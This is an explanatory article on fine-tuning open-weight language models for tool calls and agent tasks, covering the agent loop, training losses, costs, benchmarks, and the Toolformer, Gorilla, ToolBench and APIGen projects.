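# Fine-tuning open models for tool use and agent tasks

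## How a language model is taught to use tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can describe how to move a meeting but cannot open a calendar to do it. To let the model use tools, a developer gives it a list of operations. The model writes a request for one of them in a fixed format, known as a tool call or function call, and ordinary software carries it out. The software that offers the model tools, runs its calls and returns the results is called the scaffold. When a model in a scaffold chooses actions in a loop until it finishes a task, it is called an agent.

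Many developers train their models to use tools before release. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so others can continue the training. A company can adapt the model to its own software, a university group can turn a chat model into a coding agent, and someone with malicious intentions can train it to use other tools. The released model is called the starting model, and the further training is called fine-tuning. What fine-tuning can add, and how it affects a model's refusals (its trained tendency to decline harmful requests), depends primarily on how the training works.

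### One request through the loop

Suppose an employee asks a model to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday afternoon. Along with the request, the scaffold sends the model a description of each available tool, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes, usually in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The tools here might be `find_events`, `find_free_times`, `update_event` and `send_message`. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) in a syntax the model was trained on. They also take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

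The model now generates text, as it always does, but this time the text is a call:

`{"name": "find_events", "arguments": {"person": "Dana", "date": "2026-12-10"}}`

The scaffold picks out the call, searches the real calendar and gets back a record of event 4471, which runs from 10:00 to 10:45. It adds the call and the record to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The model might next output a call to `find_free_times` for Friday after noon, which returns 14:00 and 15:30, and then a call to `update_event` with the number 4471 and the new time. Once the calendar confirms the change, the model writes an ordinary sentence to the employee, and the loop ends because that sentence contains no call.

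Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." The same is true of models that people run on their own machines. In an example from *Tool use*, a page on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open-weight models, an 8-billion-parameter model writes a short JSON object between two markers, and the user's code runs the function and appends the result. Whoever operates this surrounding code, called the scaffold, therefore decides which tools exist and which calls go through. When a model is behind a company's interface, the company can at least watch the calls. With an open-weight model, the person who holds the weights usually runs the scaffold too, so no one else is in a position to watch or block the calls.

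The full record of one attempt, with the model's reasoning, calls and results, is a trajectory. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write it as a chain of actions a and feedback f that closes with an answer y:

(a₀, f₀), (a₁, f₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁), Finish(y)

For the meeting, t is 3. Coding agents often need dozens of steps, and the text piles up, because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, point out. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the trajectory ends up 20,000 tokens long, but a scaffold that has the model reread everything at every step has put 210,000 tokens through it. (Yang and colleagues call the growth exponential. In this simple case it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

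### The skills inside a call

To use a tool, a model must first write its call in a valid format. Open-weight models use incompatible formats, including JSON objects, Python-style lists and tagged blocks, so the scaffold needs a parser that matches the model. *Tool Calling*, a documentation page for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running such models, lists more than twenty parsers. vLLM can also force a valid format by letting the model choose only tokens that fit the tool's definition. According to the page, this guarantees only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". vLLM does not apply this constraint when the model itself decides whether to call a tool, so malformed calls remain possible. The page warns that Llama's smaller models often get the format wrong.

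A model can also write a valid call to the wrong tool. For example, it might message Dana to propose Friday when the employee asked it to move the meeting. Such mistakes are more likely when the list of tools is long, and OpenAI advises offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this number a soft suggestion.

The arguments must be both well-formed and correct. The model must convert "Thursday" to the correct date and use the event number that the search returned. A tool's definition can require a date in that field, but the date of the wrong Thursday would also meet that requirement.

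Sometimes the model should not call a tool. If the employee pastes in an agenda and asks for a summary, the model needs no tool. If two meetings with Dana fall on Thursday, it should ask which one the employee means. If every training example ends in a call, the model gets no practice at answering directly or asking a question instead.

An agent also has to handle tool errors. If the calendar tool returns an error because someone has locked event 4471, a capable agent tries another approach, while a weak one may repeat the same call. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, recovers from errors more gracefully with certain standard tools than with custom tools that do the same job, because its training included thousands of successful trajectories with those exact tool definitions. The company gives no figures, but if it is right, part of what any fine-tuned model gains is familiarity with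 particular tools. Measuring how much of the skill carries over requires held-out tasks, of a kind absent from the training data.

A model's ability to keep to a plan can be seen only over many calls. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. Xu and colleagues name three common weak points of general-purpose models that have not been trained for agent work: following the tool's format, getting the arguments exactly right and planning over many steps. Format is the easiest to fix with a few examples, or with no training at all. Planning is the hardest, for a reason that is partly arithmetic.

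### Why twenty steps are harder than one

Say an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a task of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 82% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

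H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Step at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy per call from 95% to 99% lets it manage tasks about five times as long, though the gain looks modest on a test of single calls. This is a major reason to fine-tune a model that already gets most calls right.

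Real agents break both assumptions. An agent that notices and repairs a mistake does better than the formula predicts. But a mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers, then had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and using a larger model did not prevent this.

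Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped this effect, so it affects current agents less than those of 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues go further, treating independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. In the studies they review, failures cluster at particular stages of a run, and some agents do well on most attempts but fail completely on others. So the 36% illustrates scale but is a poor forecast for any given agent.

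Training data should probably include trajectories in which something goes wrong, because models are most likely to fail in those situations and otherwise get little practice with them. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a new language model, describes how its developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions at which unsuccessful trajectories tended to go wrong. They then added examples built on those decisions to the complete trajectories in their training data.

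### Learning from trajectories

The simplest way to teach all this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. For an agent, the examples are trajectories. The training program runs a whole trajectory through the model and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Low probabilities add to a penalty, the loss, and training adjusts the parameters so as to shrink it. Only the model's own tokens count:

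L(θ) = − Σ mᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and xᵢ for the i-th token of the trajectory. The mask mᵢ is 1 if that token belongs to the model's reasoning, a call or the answer, and 0 if it belongs to the user's request or a tool's result. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.99 adds 0.01. Except for averaging over examples, the formula follows *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), which trains a search agent. The developers of Motif 3 also count only the model's own tokens in the loss. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does the same in training on 30,395 demonstrations.

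Tool results stay in the text that the model reads but are left out of the training loss. In the meeting example, the record of event 4471 came from the calendar. Training the model to predict that record would give it practice at inventing calendar entries, but when the model is in use, the scaffold supplies the real ones.

This loss treats the call in the example as the only right answer, even though an agent could just as well check Friday's free times before looking up Thursday's event. *PACT* (2026) therefore gives the example calls less and less weight as training proceeds. *ACC* (2026) criticizes the loss for a different problem, which it calls a "supervision blind spot". Before the final answer, the loss rewards only the choice of the next move, and the tool results receive a training signal only indirectly, through the tokens that come after them. *ACC* concludes that a model trained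 this way never learns to combine evidence scattered over many turns. That seems too strong, since the loss on the final answer also gives a training signal to the results the answer uses. But the answer may be only a few hundred tokens at the end of a very long trajectory, and the rest of the loss concerns the choice of each next move.

People can write the trajectories by hand, but most projects have a stronger model, the teacher, work through tasks in a scaffold. They then filter out the bad attempts and train a smaller model, the student, on the rest. In *SERA*, an account of training an open coding agent, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) say the method's main limit is that the student rarely performs much better than the teacher. They did see students outperform their teachers, but only modestly. This limit matters most for the best models, which have no stronger teacher. Someone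 fine-tuning an open-weight model can usually find one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no teacher. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt (for example, by checking whether the meeting is now on Friday afternoon), and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A strong model can improve this way beyond the level of any available teacher, but a weak one mostly fails, and Shen and colleagues note that it then has little to learn from. This is one reason to begin with SFT. RL also takes far more engineering. Every attempt needs a live, isolated environment, the attempts have to run during training, and the outcome is sensitive to settings and even to the random seed.

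With SFT or RL, the trainer must also decide how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. A common setup uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store its value, its gradient and the running averages used to compute updates. A 32-billion-parameter model then needs about 512 gigabytes, more than six times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. LoRA avoids most of this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Where the model has a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses W + BA, in which B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 5,000 by 5,000 and the narrow side is 16, the trainer adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The fixed weights take 2 bytes each, or 64 gigabytes in total, so the job just fits on a single H100. The finished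 adapter is a small separate file that its maker can share without the model. However, an adapter cannot express every change that full fine-tuning can, and this limitation matters more as the training set grows.

### What a training run costs

As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes about four.

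Take 1,000 trajectories of 20,000 tokens each and three passes over them, which makes 60 million tokens. For a model of 32 billion parameters the rule gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes that computation in about 8 hours. Masked tokens count in full because the model still has to process the tool results. A LoRA adapter saves up to a third of the computation because the program doesn't have to compute changes to the fixed weights. Full fine-tuning would need the memory of about eight chips, and would finish in a little over an hour. The rule leaves out attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones and adds noticeably to the computation at 20,000 tokens.

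The estimate above leaves out larger costs outside the training run. Shen and colleagues report that generating data and training together took 40 GPU-days and cost $2,000, or about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the run above costs less than $20. They put the cost of SWE-smith, an earlier method of making coding trajectories, at about $0.52 per trajectory, so a thousand would cost $520, about thirty times as much as training on them. Failed runs add to the total, because finding the right learning rate, mix of data and number of passes usually takes more than one attempt, and each attempt takes another 8 hours. Evaluation adds further costs, since every test of an agent means running it through hundreds of long tasks, preferably several times.

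### Three common tests

Two common benchmarks in this field are the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and SWE-bench Verified. The leaderboard tests whether a model writes correct calls, alone and in sequence, and whether it abstains when it should. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a coding agent can fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, using hidden tests to check the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

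τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline while following a written policy, and it judges the result mainly by the final state of the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, also introduced a stricter measure than the average score: the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all of eight. If every task had been equally hard and failures had struck at random, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the failures must have fallen heavily on certain tasks. Those scores are now history. Sierra, the company that runs the benchmark, has since corrected faulty tasks and added harder settings in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, among them a bank whose rules the agent must find in 698 documents.

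An agent's score on any such test depends on both the model and the scaffold. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and that no study they found cleanly separates the two contributions. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model is fair only if both ran in the same scaffold. Even then, a fine-tuned model that scores higher may have learned that scaffold's tools better than it learned the task.

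## Toolformer and Gorilla: the first fine-tunes for tool calls

Two projects from 2023 set the pattern for training freely available models to write tool calls. In February, a group mostly at Meta released the paper on Toolformer, a small model that could look things up and do sums through outside programs. In May, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with Gorilla, which wrote the code for loading any of 1,645 machine-learning models. A 2022 system called TALM had already learned to use a calculator and a search engine in a similar way to Toolformer, but only through separate training for particular tasks. An ordinary open-weight model of 2026 uses tools better than any of the three. Toolformer and Gorilla still matter because every later project has had to decide who writes the training examples. Toolformer used examples written by the model being trained, while Gorilla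 used examples written by a stronger model.

### How Toolformer made its own examples

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an openly released model with 6.7 billion parameters. They gave it five tools: a calculator for the four basic operations, a Wikipedia search engine, a calendar that returned the date, a translator into English, and a question-answering system called Atlas, which was itself a language model. They wrote only a handful of demonstrations for each tool. GPT-J produced the rest of the training data by inserting tool calls into text from ordinary web pages.

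To get those calls, the researchers showed GPT-J a few passages with calls written into them, followed by a new passage to treat the same way. By default they looked for places where GPT-J gave at least a 5% probability to starting a call, took up to five such places per passage, and had the model write up to five candidate calls at each. They then ran every candidate on the actual tool. Most of the candidates were useless, so the method depended on a filter:

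L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L is GPT-J's loss on the text that comes straight after the call. L⁺ is the loss when the model has seen both the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but without its result. The researchers kept a call only if its result lowered the loss by at least the threshold τ, which was 1.0 for most tools. They counted only the next five tokens, with falling weights:

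L = − (5 log P₁ + 4 log P₂ + 3 log P₃ + 2 log P₄ + log P₅) / 15

Here P₁ is the probability that GPT-J gives to the first token after the call, P₂ the probability of the second, and so on.

The sentence "The hall has 26 rows of 48 seats, 1248 seats in all" is an invented example. GPT-J generates the candidate call `Calculator(26 * 48)` just before the total, and the calculator returns 1248. To simplify the arithmetic, this example treats 1248 as one token and assumes that the four tokens after it add 0.40 to the loss in every case.

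| What GPT-J has seen before the total | Probability of "1248" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1% | 1.94 |
| The call without its result | 3% | 1.57 |
| The call and its result | 90% | 0.44 |

L⁻ is 1.57, the smaller of the first two losses, and L⁺ is 0.44. The difference is 1.13, so the filter keeps the call. If GPT-J had proposed `Calculator(48 / 26)`, the result of 1.85 would not have made 1248 more likely, and the filter would have rejected the call. The middle row is needed because the expression "26 * 48" can itself help the model predict the product, and the filter should measure only what the tool's result adds. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because when only the first token benefits, its probability has to rise about twentyfold (e³) to lower the loss by 1.0.

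Toolformer fine-tuned GPT-J on the original passages with the surviving calls and results inserted. It used the standard language-modelling objective and did not mask the tool results. In use, the model generated text until it produced an arrow, which marked where a result should follow. A simple scaffold then ran the tool, inserted the result and resumed generation.

The filter left very uneven amounts of data. At a threshold of 1.0, it kept 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches, 20,587 with calendar calls, 18,526 with questions to Atlas, 1,034 with translations and 994 with calculations. Ordinary web pages seldom contain a sum that the reader could check. To get more examples, Schick and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which gave them 3,680 and 3,156 examples. Even so, they had to process more than a million documents to get a few thousand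 useful calculator calls. They capped the training set at 25,000 examples per tool.

Whether a tool's result helps the model predict the next few words is also only a rough guide to whether the result is useful. One web page contained the phrase "catch this fast train to success", and a Wikipedia search for it returned a paragraph about a Canadian rock single. This irrelevant result lowered the loss by 0.92, while a sensible calendar call on another page lowered it by only 0.33. A more basic limit is that the filter needs text that the tool's result can help predict. This suits tools that return information, but it gives no obvious way to teach calls made for their effects, such as moving a meeting or sending a message.

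The fine-tuning took little compute. It ran for at most 2,000 steps of 128 passages, each up to 1,024 tokens, for a maximum of 262 million tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁹ operations, slightly less than the example run in the previous section. The researchers' eight A100 chips, each perhaps a third as fast as an H100, could have finished it in about three hours. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts Toolformer's total training at 1.5 × 10²² operations. Nearly all of that went into training GPT-J before the tool fine-tuning, which added less than a thousandth to the total. Producing the examples probably took more compute than the fine-tuning. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of the field, counts about 3.9 billion tokens processed for the calculator skill alone.

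### What the calls added

Schick and colleagues tested the model on LAMA, a set of statements that are each missing a final fact, and on three collections of short math word problems. They compared it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which is about 25 times the size of GPT-J. They also ran Toolformer with tool calls disabled, which separates the effect of the tools from that of the extra training.

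| Test (% correct) | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA: SQuAD | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| LAMA: Google-RE | 4.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| LAMA: T-REx | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Maths: ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Maths: SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Maths: MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |

The calculator explains Toolformer's large gains in mathematics. Toolformer called it on 97.9% of the problems, and without tool calls it lost more than half of its score on every problem set. GPT-3 had no calculator and was the original version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The comparison therefore shows how much a calculator helps a model that is bad at arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a small model had become as capable as a big one.

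The LAMA result needs more caution because Toolformer sent 98.1% of those statements to Atlas, so GPT-3 was being compared with two language models, one of which specialized in answering factual questions. On three question-answering sets, the researchers disabled Atlas because it would have made the task trivial, and left Toolformer with Wikipedia search. Toolformer still beat GPT-J but fell behind GPT-3, scoring 48.8% on TriviaQA against GPT-3's 65.9%. The researchers attributed the gap to the simple search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query after a bad result.

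The translator helped Toolformer on questions in six languages, but training on more web text had made the model worse in some of them, and its average score was slightly below GPT-J's. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* measures the benefit of tools by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. For Toolformer, this ranged from none to more than 20 times the original compute, depending on the task.

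Toolformer had learned less about when to call a tool than its usage rates suggest. A model normally writes its most likely next token, but Schick and colleagues let Toolformer start a call whenever the mark that opens one was among its ten most likely tokens. Without this rule, it made calls on 40.3% of the statements in the T-REx set and only 8.5% of the questions in Web Questions. With the rule, those rates rose to 98.1% and 100%, and the Web Questions score rose from 19.3% to 26.3%. Without the rule, the model was somewhat selective, tending to make calls on the statements it would otherwise have got wrong. The rule produced the best scores but removed most of that selectivity. The researchers also found that small changes in the wording of an input could determine whether the model made a call.

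The benefit of tools also depended on model size. Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. Models of 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them, apart from some benefit from Wikipedia search. Tools helped more generally from around 775 million parameters. A version of the paper published later in 2023 added a test on the stronger LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and Wikipedia search no longer helped there. A tool helps only if it provides information or computation that the model can't manage alone, and models have since become able to do more without tools.

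Toolformer's most important limit was that it could not chain tool calls. At test time it could make only one call per input, to keep it from calling tools in an endless loop. Lifting this restriction would not have been enough, because the calls for each tool were generated independently, so the training data contained no example of one call using the result of another. This limit showed on TEMPLAMA, a test that asks about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. The sensible approach is to get today's date from the calendar and then ask Atlas a question that includes the date, but Toolformer used the calendar on only 0.2% of these questions. On another set, the date alone was enough to work out the answer, with questions like "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?" Toolformer used the calendar on about half of those and scored 27.3%, up from GPT-J's 3.9%.

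### Gorilla and its catalogue of 1,645 calls

Toolformer was trained to use a fixed set of five tools. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addressed the case where there are far too many tools to list in a prompt and many are nearly alike. Its tools were APIs, the commands through which one program uses another. These particular APIs load ready-made machine-learning models from public catalogues. Patil, Zhang and colleagues took 94 from TorchHub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from Hugging Face, where they chose the 20 most downloaded models in each category. If a user asks for something to detect animals in a zoo's video, the right output is a line of code that loads a suitable object-detection model.

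For each of the 1,645 APIs, the researchers turned the documentation into a structured record and had GPT-4 write ten instructions that the API could fulfill but that didn't name it. People wrote only 18 examples to guide GPT-4. The researchers released the resulting 16,450 pairs of instructions and API calls, along with a test, as APIBench. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the training portion for five passes. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens per example, this took at most about 144 million tokens and 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than $30 of computing at $2 per GPU-hour, not including GPT-4's fees for writing the instructions.

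Scoring the calls was harder than writing them. Running each one would have meant installing a different set of software and downloading a different model every time, and dozens of image classifiers might satisfy the same request. Patil and colleagues compared the structure of the code instead. A program parses the model's output into a syntax tree, in which the function is the root and its arguments are the branches, and looks for a matching tree in the catalogue. Take this call:

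`torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`

The function, the source `pytorch/vision` and the model `densenet121` must all match an entry. The program ignores the last argument because it is optional. Differences in spacing or layout don't affect the match, though they would if the program compared the raw text.

The researchers also used this comparison to define hallucination precisely. A call is a hallucination if it matches no API in the catalogue, and an error if it matches a real API that is wrong for the request, so accuracy, hallucination and error add up to 100%. For example, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a line that loaded the placeholder "your_model_name", which counted as a hallucination. The definition is less reliable when the catalogue is incomplete. The Hugging Face list covered only 925 of some 203,000 models, so there the researchers tested Gorilla's rivals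 more leniently, checking only whether they named the right category of task.

For the version of the paper published in 2024, Patil and colleagues checked syntax-tree matching against human review on 100 randomly chosen Gorilla outputs. Both methods judged the same 78 calls correct. Only 72 of the 100 outputs ran, however, because the model had also written supporting code around the calls, and some of that code had bugs.

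With no documentation to consult, Gorilla got 59% of the TorchHub requests right, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5 and 39% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On TensorFlow Hub, Gorilla got 84% right and GPT-4 got 18%. LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning scored zero on both. Gorilla hallucinated in 7% of its TorchHub calls and GPT-4 in 37%.

These scores come from new instructions for familiar APIs. Patil and colleagues divided the instructions between training and test, and each API had ten of them, so nearly every API in the test had also appeared in training under other wording. Gorilla had in effect memorized a catalogue that GPT-4 had to recall from whatever it had happened to read. That is a real skill and a useful one, but the zero-documentation test contains almost no held-out tools. It also understates what GPT-4 could do with a little help. In a later comparison, three worked examples in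 the prompt brought GPT-4 level with Gorilla on TorchHub, at 75.8% each, and to 77% against 84% on TensorFlow Hub. Only on Hugging Face did Gorilla keep a wide lead. (The same comparison gives both models higher TorchHub scores than the earlier one, without explaining why, so the 20-point gap is more trustworthy than either figure alone.)

### The damage from a wrong page

Because a memorized catalogue of APIs goes out of date, Patil and colleagues trained a second version of Gorilla with an API's documentation attached to each instruction, a method they call retriever-aware training. When the model is used, a search program called a retriever finds the page that seems to fit the request and adds it to the prompt. The researchers tested a keyword-based retriever, one based on an OpenAI model, and an idealized one that always supplied the right page.

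| Gorilla's training | Page in the prompt at test time | TorchHub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documentation | None | 59% | 72% | 84% |
| Without documentation | From keyword search | 38% | 11% | 34% |
| Without documentation | From OpenAI-based search | 60% | 28% | 52% |
| Without documentation | Always the right one | 55% | 46% | 83% |
| With documentation | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
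| With documentation | From keyword search | 40% | 17% | 42% |
| With documentation | From OpenAI-based search | 62% | 47% | 65% |
| With documentation | Always the right one | 67% | 91% | 94% |

A poor retriever was worse than none. Keyword search cut the first version's accuracy on Hugging Face from 72% to 11%, because it usually retrieved the wrong page from among hundreds of similar ones. The second version scored highest of all when given the right page, but failed completely without a page.

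Retriever-aware training seems not to have taught Gorilla to ignore irrelevant pages, although Patil and colleagues write in their later version that the model learns to "judge" the retriever and fall back on what it learned in training. With keyword search on Hugging Face, 77% of the second version's calls went to a real API that was wrong for the request and only 6% were hallucinations, as one would expect from a model that copies whatever page it gets. A likely reason is that the page attached in training was always the correct one, so the model saw no examples of ignoring a wrong page.

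Copying from the documentation lets Gorilla adapt to changes in it without further training. When the researchers edited the documentation to point to a newer model or another source, Gorilla changed its call to match. The paper gives a couple of examples of this but no success rate.

In the row where models were given the right page, GPT-3.5 scored 66%, 90% and 95% without special training, practically the same as Gorilla, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning was worth. For a capable model, the hard part was finding the tool, and reading its description was enough to write the call. A weaker model needed more help, as LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning stayed below 20% even with the right page. Fine-tuning brought a small open-weight model up to the level of a commercial one at this narrow job, and took only a few hours on eight chips.

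Gorilla's task was narrow. Each request called for one line of code, and the model got no result back to act on. *What Are Tools Anyway?* lists Gorilla's benchmark among those that never execute the calls. Requests with a condition, such as a minimum accuracy for the image classifier, were harder. Without documentation, Gorilla met the condition in 48% of cases, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Even at its best score without documentation, 84% per call, Gorilla would complete a task of five independent calls only about 42% of the time.

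### What later training kept

Later projects kept Toolformer's cycle of having a model propose calls, running them and training on those that pass an automatic test, but mainly changed the test. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer questions with a calculator, a search engine and a translator, and kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. This test is simpler than comparing losses, and it can judge a whole attempt instead of a single call. Accuracy rose by only 3.7% on questions about obscure facts, and results elsewhere were mixed. The starting model could already use the tools when a prompt described them. On grade-school mathematics, it did slightly better by reasoning step by step without tools (67%) than with them (64%), so the calculator had much less to add than it had for GPT-J.

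Gorilla had a stronger model write requests from a tool's documentation, which became a standard way to make function-calling data. Putting tool descriptions in the prompt became the normal way to present tools. The Berkeley leaderboard, which grew out of Gorilla, still scores calls by matching syntax trees, as Gorilla did (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026), and it also executes some of the calls (*APIGen*, 2024).

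Neither Toolformer nor Gorilla produced data in which a model uses the result of one call to choose the next. Within months of Gorilla's release, *ToolLLM* (2023) reported that Gorilla could not be tested on the ToolLLM benchmark because its tasks required several tools and steps.

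## ToolBench and its successors: machine-made function-calling data

Gorilla's training data had no examples in which one call depends on the result of another. *ToolLLM*, a July 2023 paper from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, introduced a dataset called ToolBench to supply them. ChatGPT wrote both the tasks and the solutions, using thousands of real web services. Most function-calling datasets since then have used the same method. They differ mainly in how their creators catch the generating model's mistakes and in how much conversation they contain.

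### Sixteen thousand web APIs

The team collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer services such as weather reports and sports scores. They discarded the ones that failed, responded slowly or returned useless output, which left 16,464. They then showed ChatGPT the documentation for a few related APIs at a time and asked it for tasks that would need them. ChatGPT wrote nearly 200,000 usable tasks, guided by only 48 samples that people had written.

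ChatGPT also had to solve the tasks by calling the real APIs, and it often failed. With the usual method, ReAct, it followed a single path, so one bad early call could ruin the whole attempt. The team let ChatGPT turn back by calling a function named "Finish by Giving Up". The software then returned to an earlier step, listed what ChatGPT had already tried there and asked for something different. This is a depth-first tree search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. In a trial, it raised ChatGPT's pass rate from 35.3% to 63.8%. Repeating ReAct until it had cost as much as the tree search gave 44.5%.

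The team kept the 126,486 tasks that ChatGPT solved, with their solutions, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on them for two passes. If every example had the maximum 8,192 tokens, training would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or $120 of computing at $2 per GPU-hour. With tree search, the resulting model, ToolLLaMA, passed 66.7% of the test tasks, slightly more than ChatGPT. Vicuna and Alpaca, two chat models built on the original LLaMA, passed none.

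These scores were not very reliable. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 44.4% of calls to ToolBench's APIs still succeeded by early 2024. The grader, ChatGPT, was a bigger problem. It decided whether each task was solvable, and a task it judged unsolvable counted as a pass by default. Guo and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt the same 200 tasks three times with tree search and three times without. The grader judged 151 to 168 of the tasks solvable after the runs without tree search, but only 116 to 132 after the runs with it. Tree search therefore raised the pass rate from about 34% to 51%, even though the number of answers the grader judged correct barely changed (16 to 20 without it, 17 to 22 with it).

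Guo and colleagues repaired the test by storing API responses and having GPT-4 simulate the APIs that no longer worked. They kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of three models judged solvable, and used GPT-4 as the grader.

| Model | Original, single path | Original, tree search | Repaired, single path | Repaired, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% | 33.9% | 46.6% |
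| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% | 46.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% | 58.5% |

Tree search still helps on the repaired test, but ToolLLaMA is now 16 points behind its teacher. The single-path scores are closer to what an agent could achieve in practice, because an agent can retry a weather lookup but cannot take back a message it has sent. *ToolGate* (2026) still describes ToolBench as a widely adopted benchmark and source of data.

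### One example through three checks

In *APIGen* (2024), researchers at Salesforce rebuilt the process around stricter checks. They kept only 3,539 of ToolBench's APIs, removing those that had stopped working, had poor documentation or took no parameters, and added 134 Python functions. Open-weight teacher models then generated 40,000 candidate examples each.

One example in the paper uses a tool called `weather_api.get_current_weather`, which takes a required `location` and an optional `units`. The teacher reads the tool's description and a few sample items, then writes a user's question, "What is the weather in Palo Alto?", and the call that answers it. A program checks that the call is valid JSON and uses only functions and arguments that exist, then runs it. Finally, another language model judges whether the question, call and result match. The accepted call below comes from the paper,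 and the three faulty ones are invented. The percentages show what happened to all candidates from the strongest and weakest teachers.

| Outcome | Arguments in the call | Reason | DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | DeepSeek-Coder (33B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails format check | `{"city": "Palo Alto"}` | The tool has no `city` argument | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Fails execution check | `{"location": "Palo Alto", "units": "warm"}` | The service returns an error | 8.4% | 38.7% |
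| Fails meaning check | `{"location": "Palo, Iowa"}` | The call works but reports on the wrong town | 5.4% | 16.1% |
| Accepted | `{"location": "Palo Alto", "units": "Celsius"}` | | 84.2% | 34.4% |

The accepted item joins the training set and can also serve as a sample in later prompts. It isn't perfect, since the user never mentioned Celsius. Three people inspected 600 accepted items and found minor faults, such as inaccurate values or unnecessary calls, in 28 of them.

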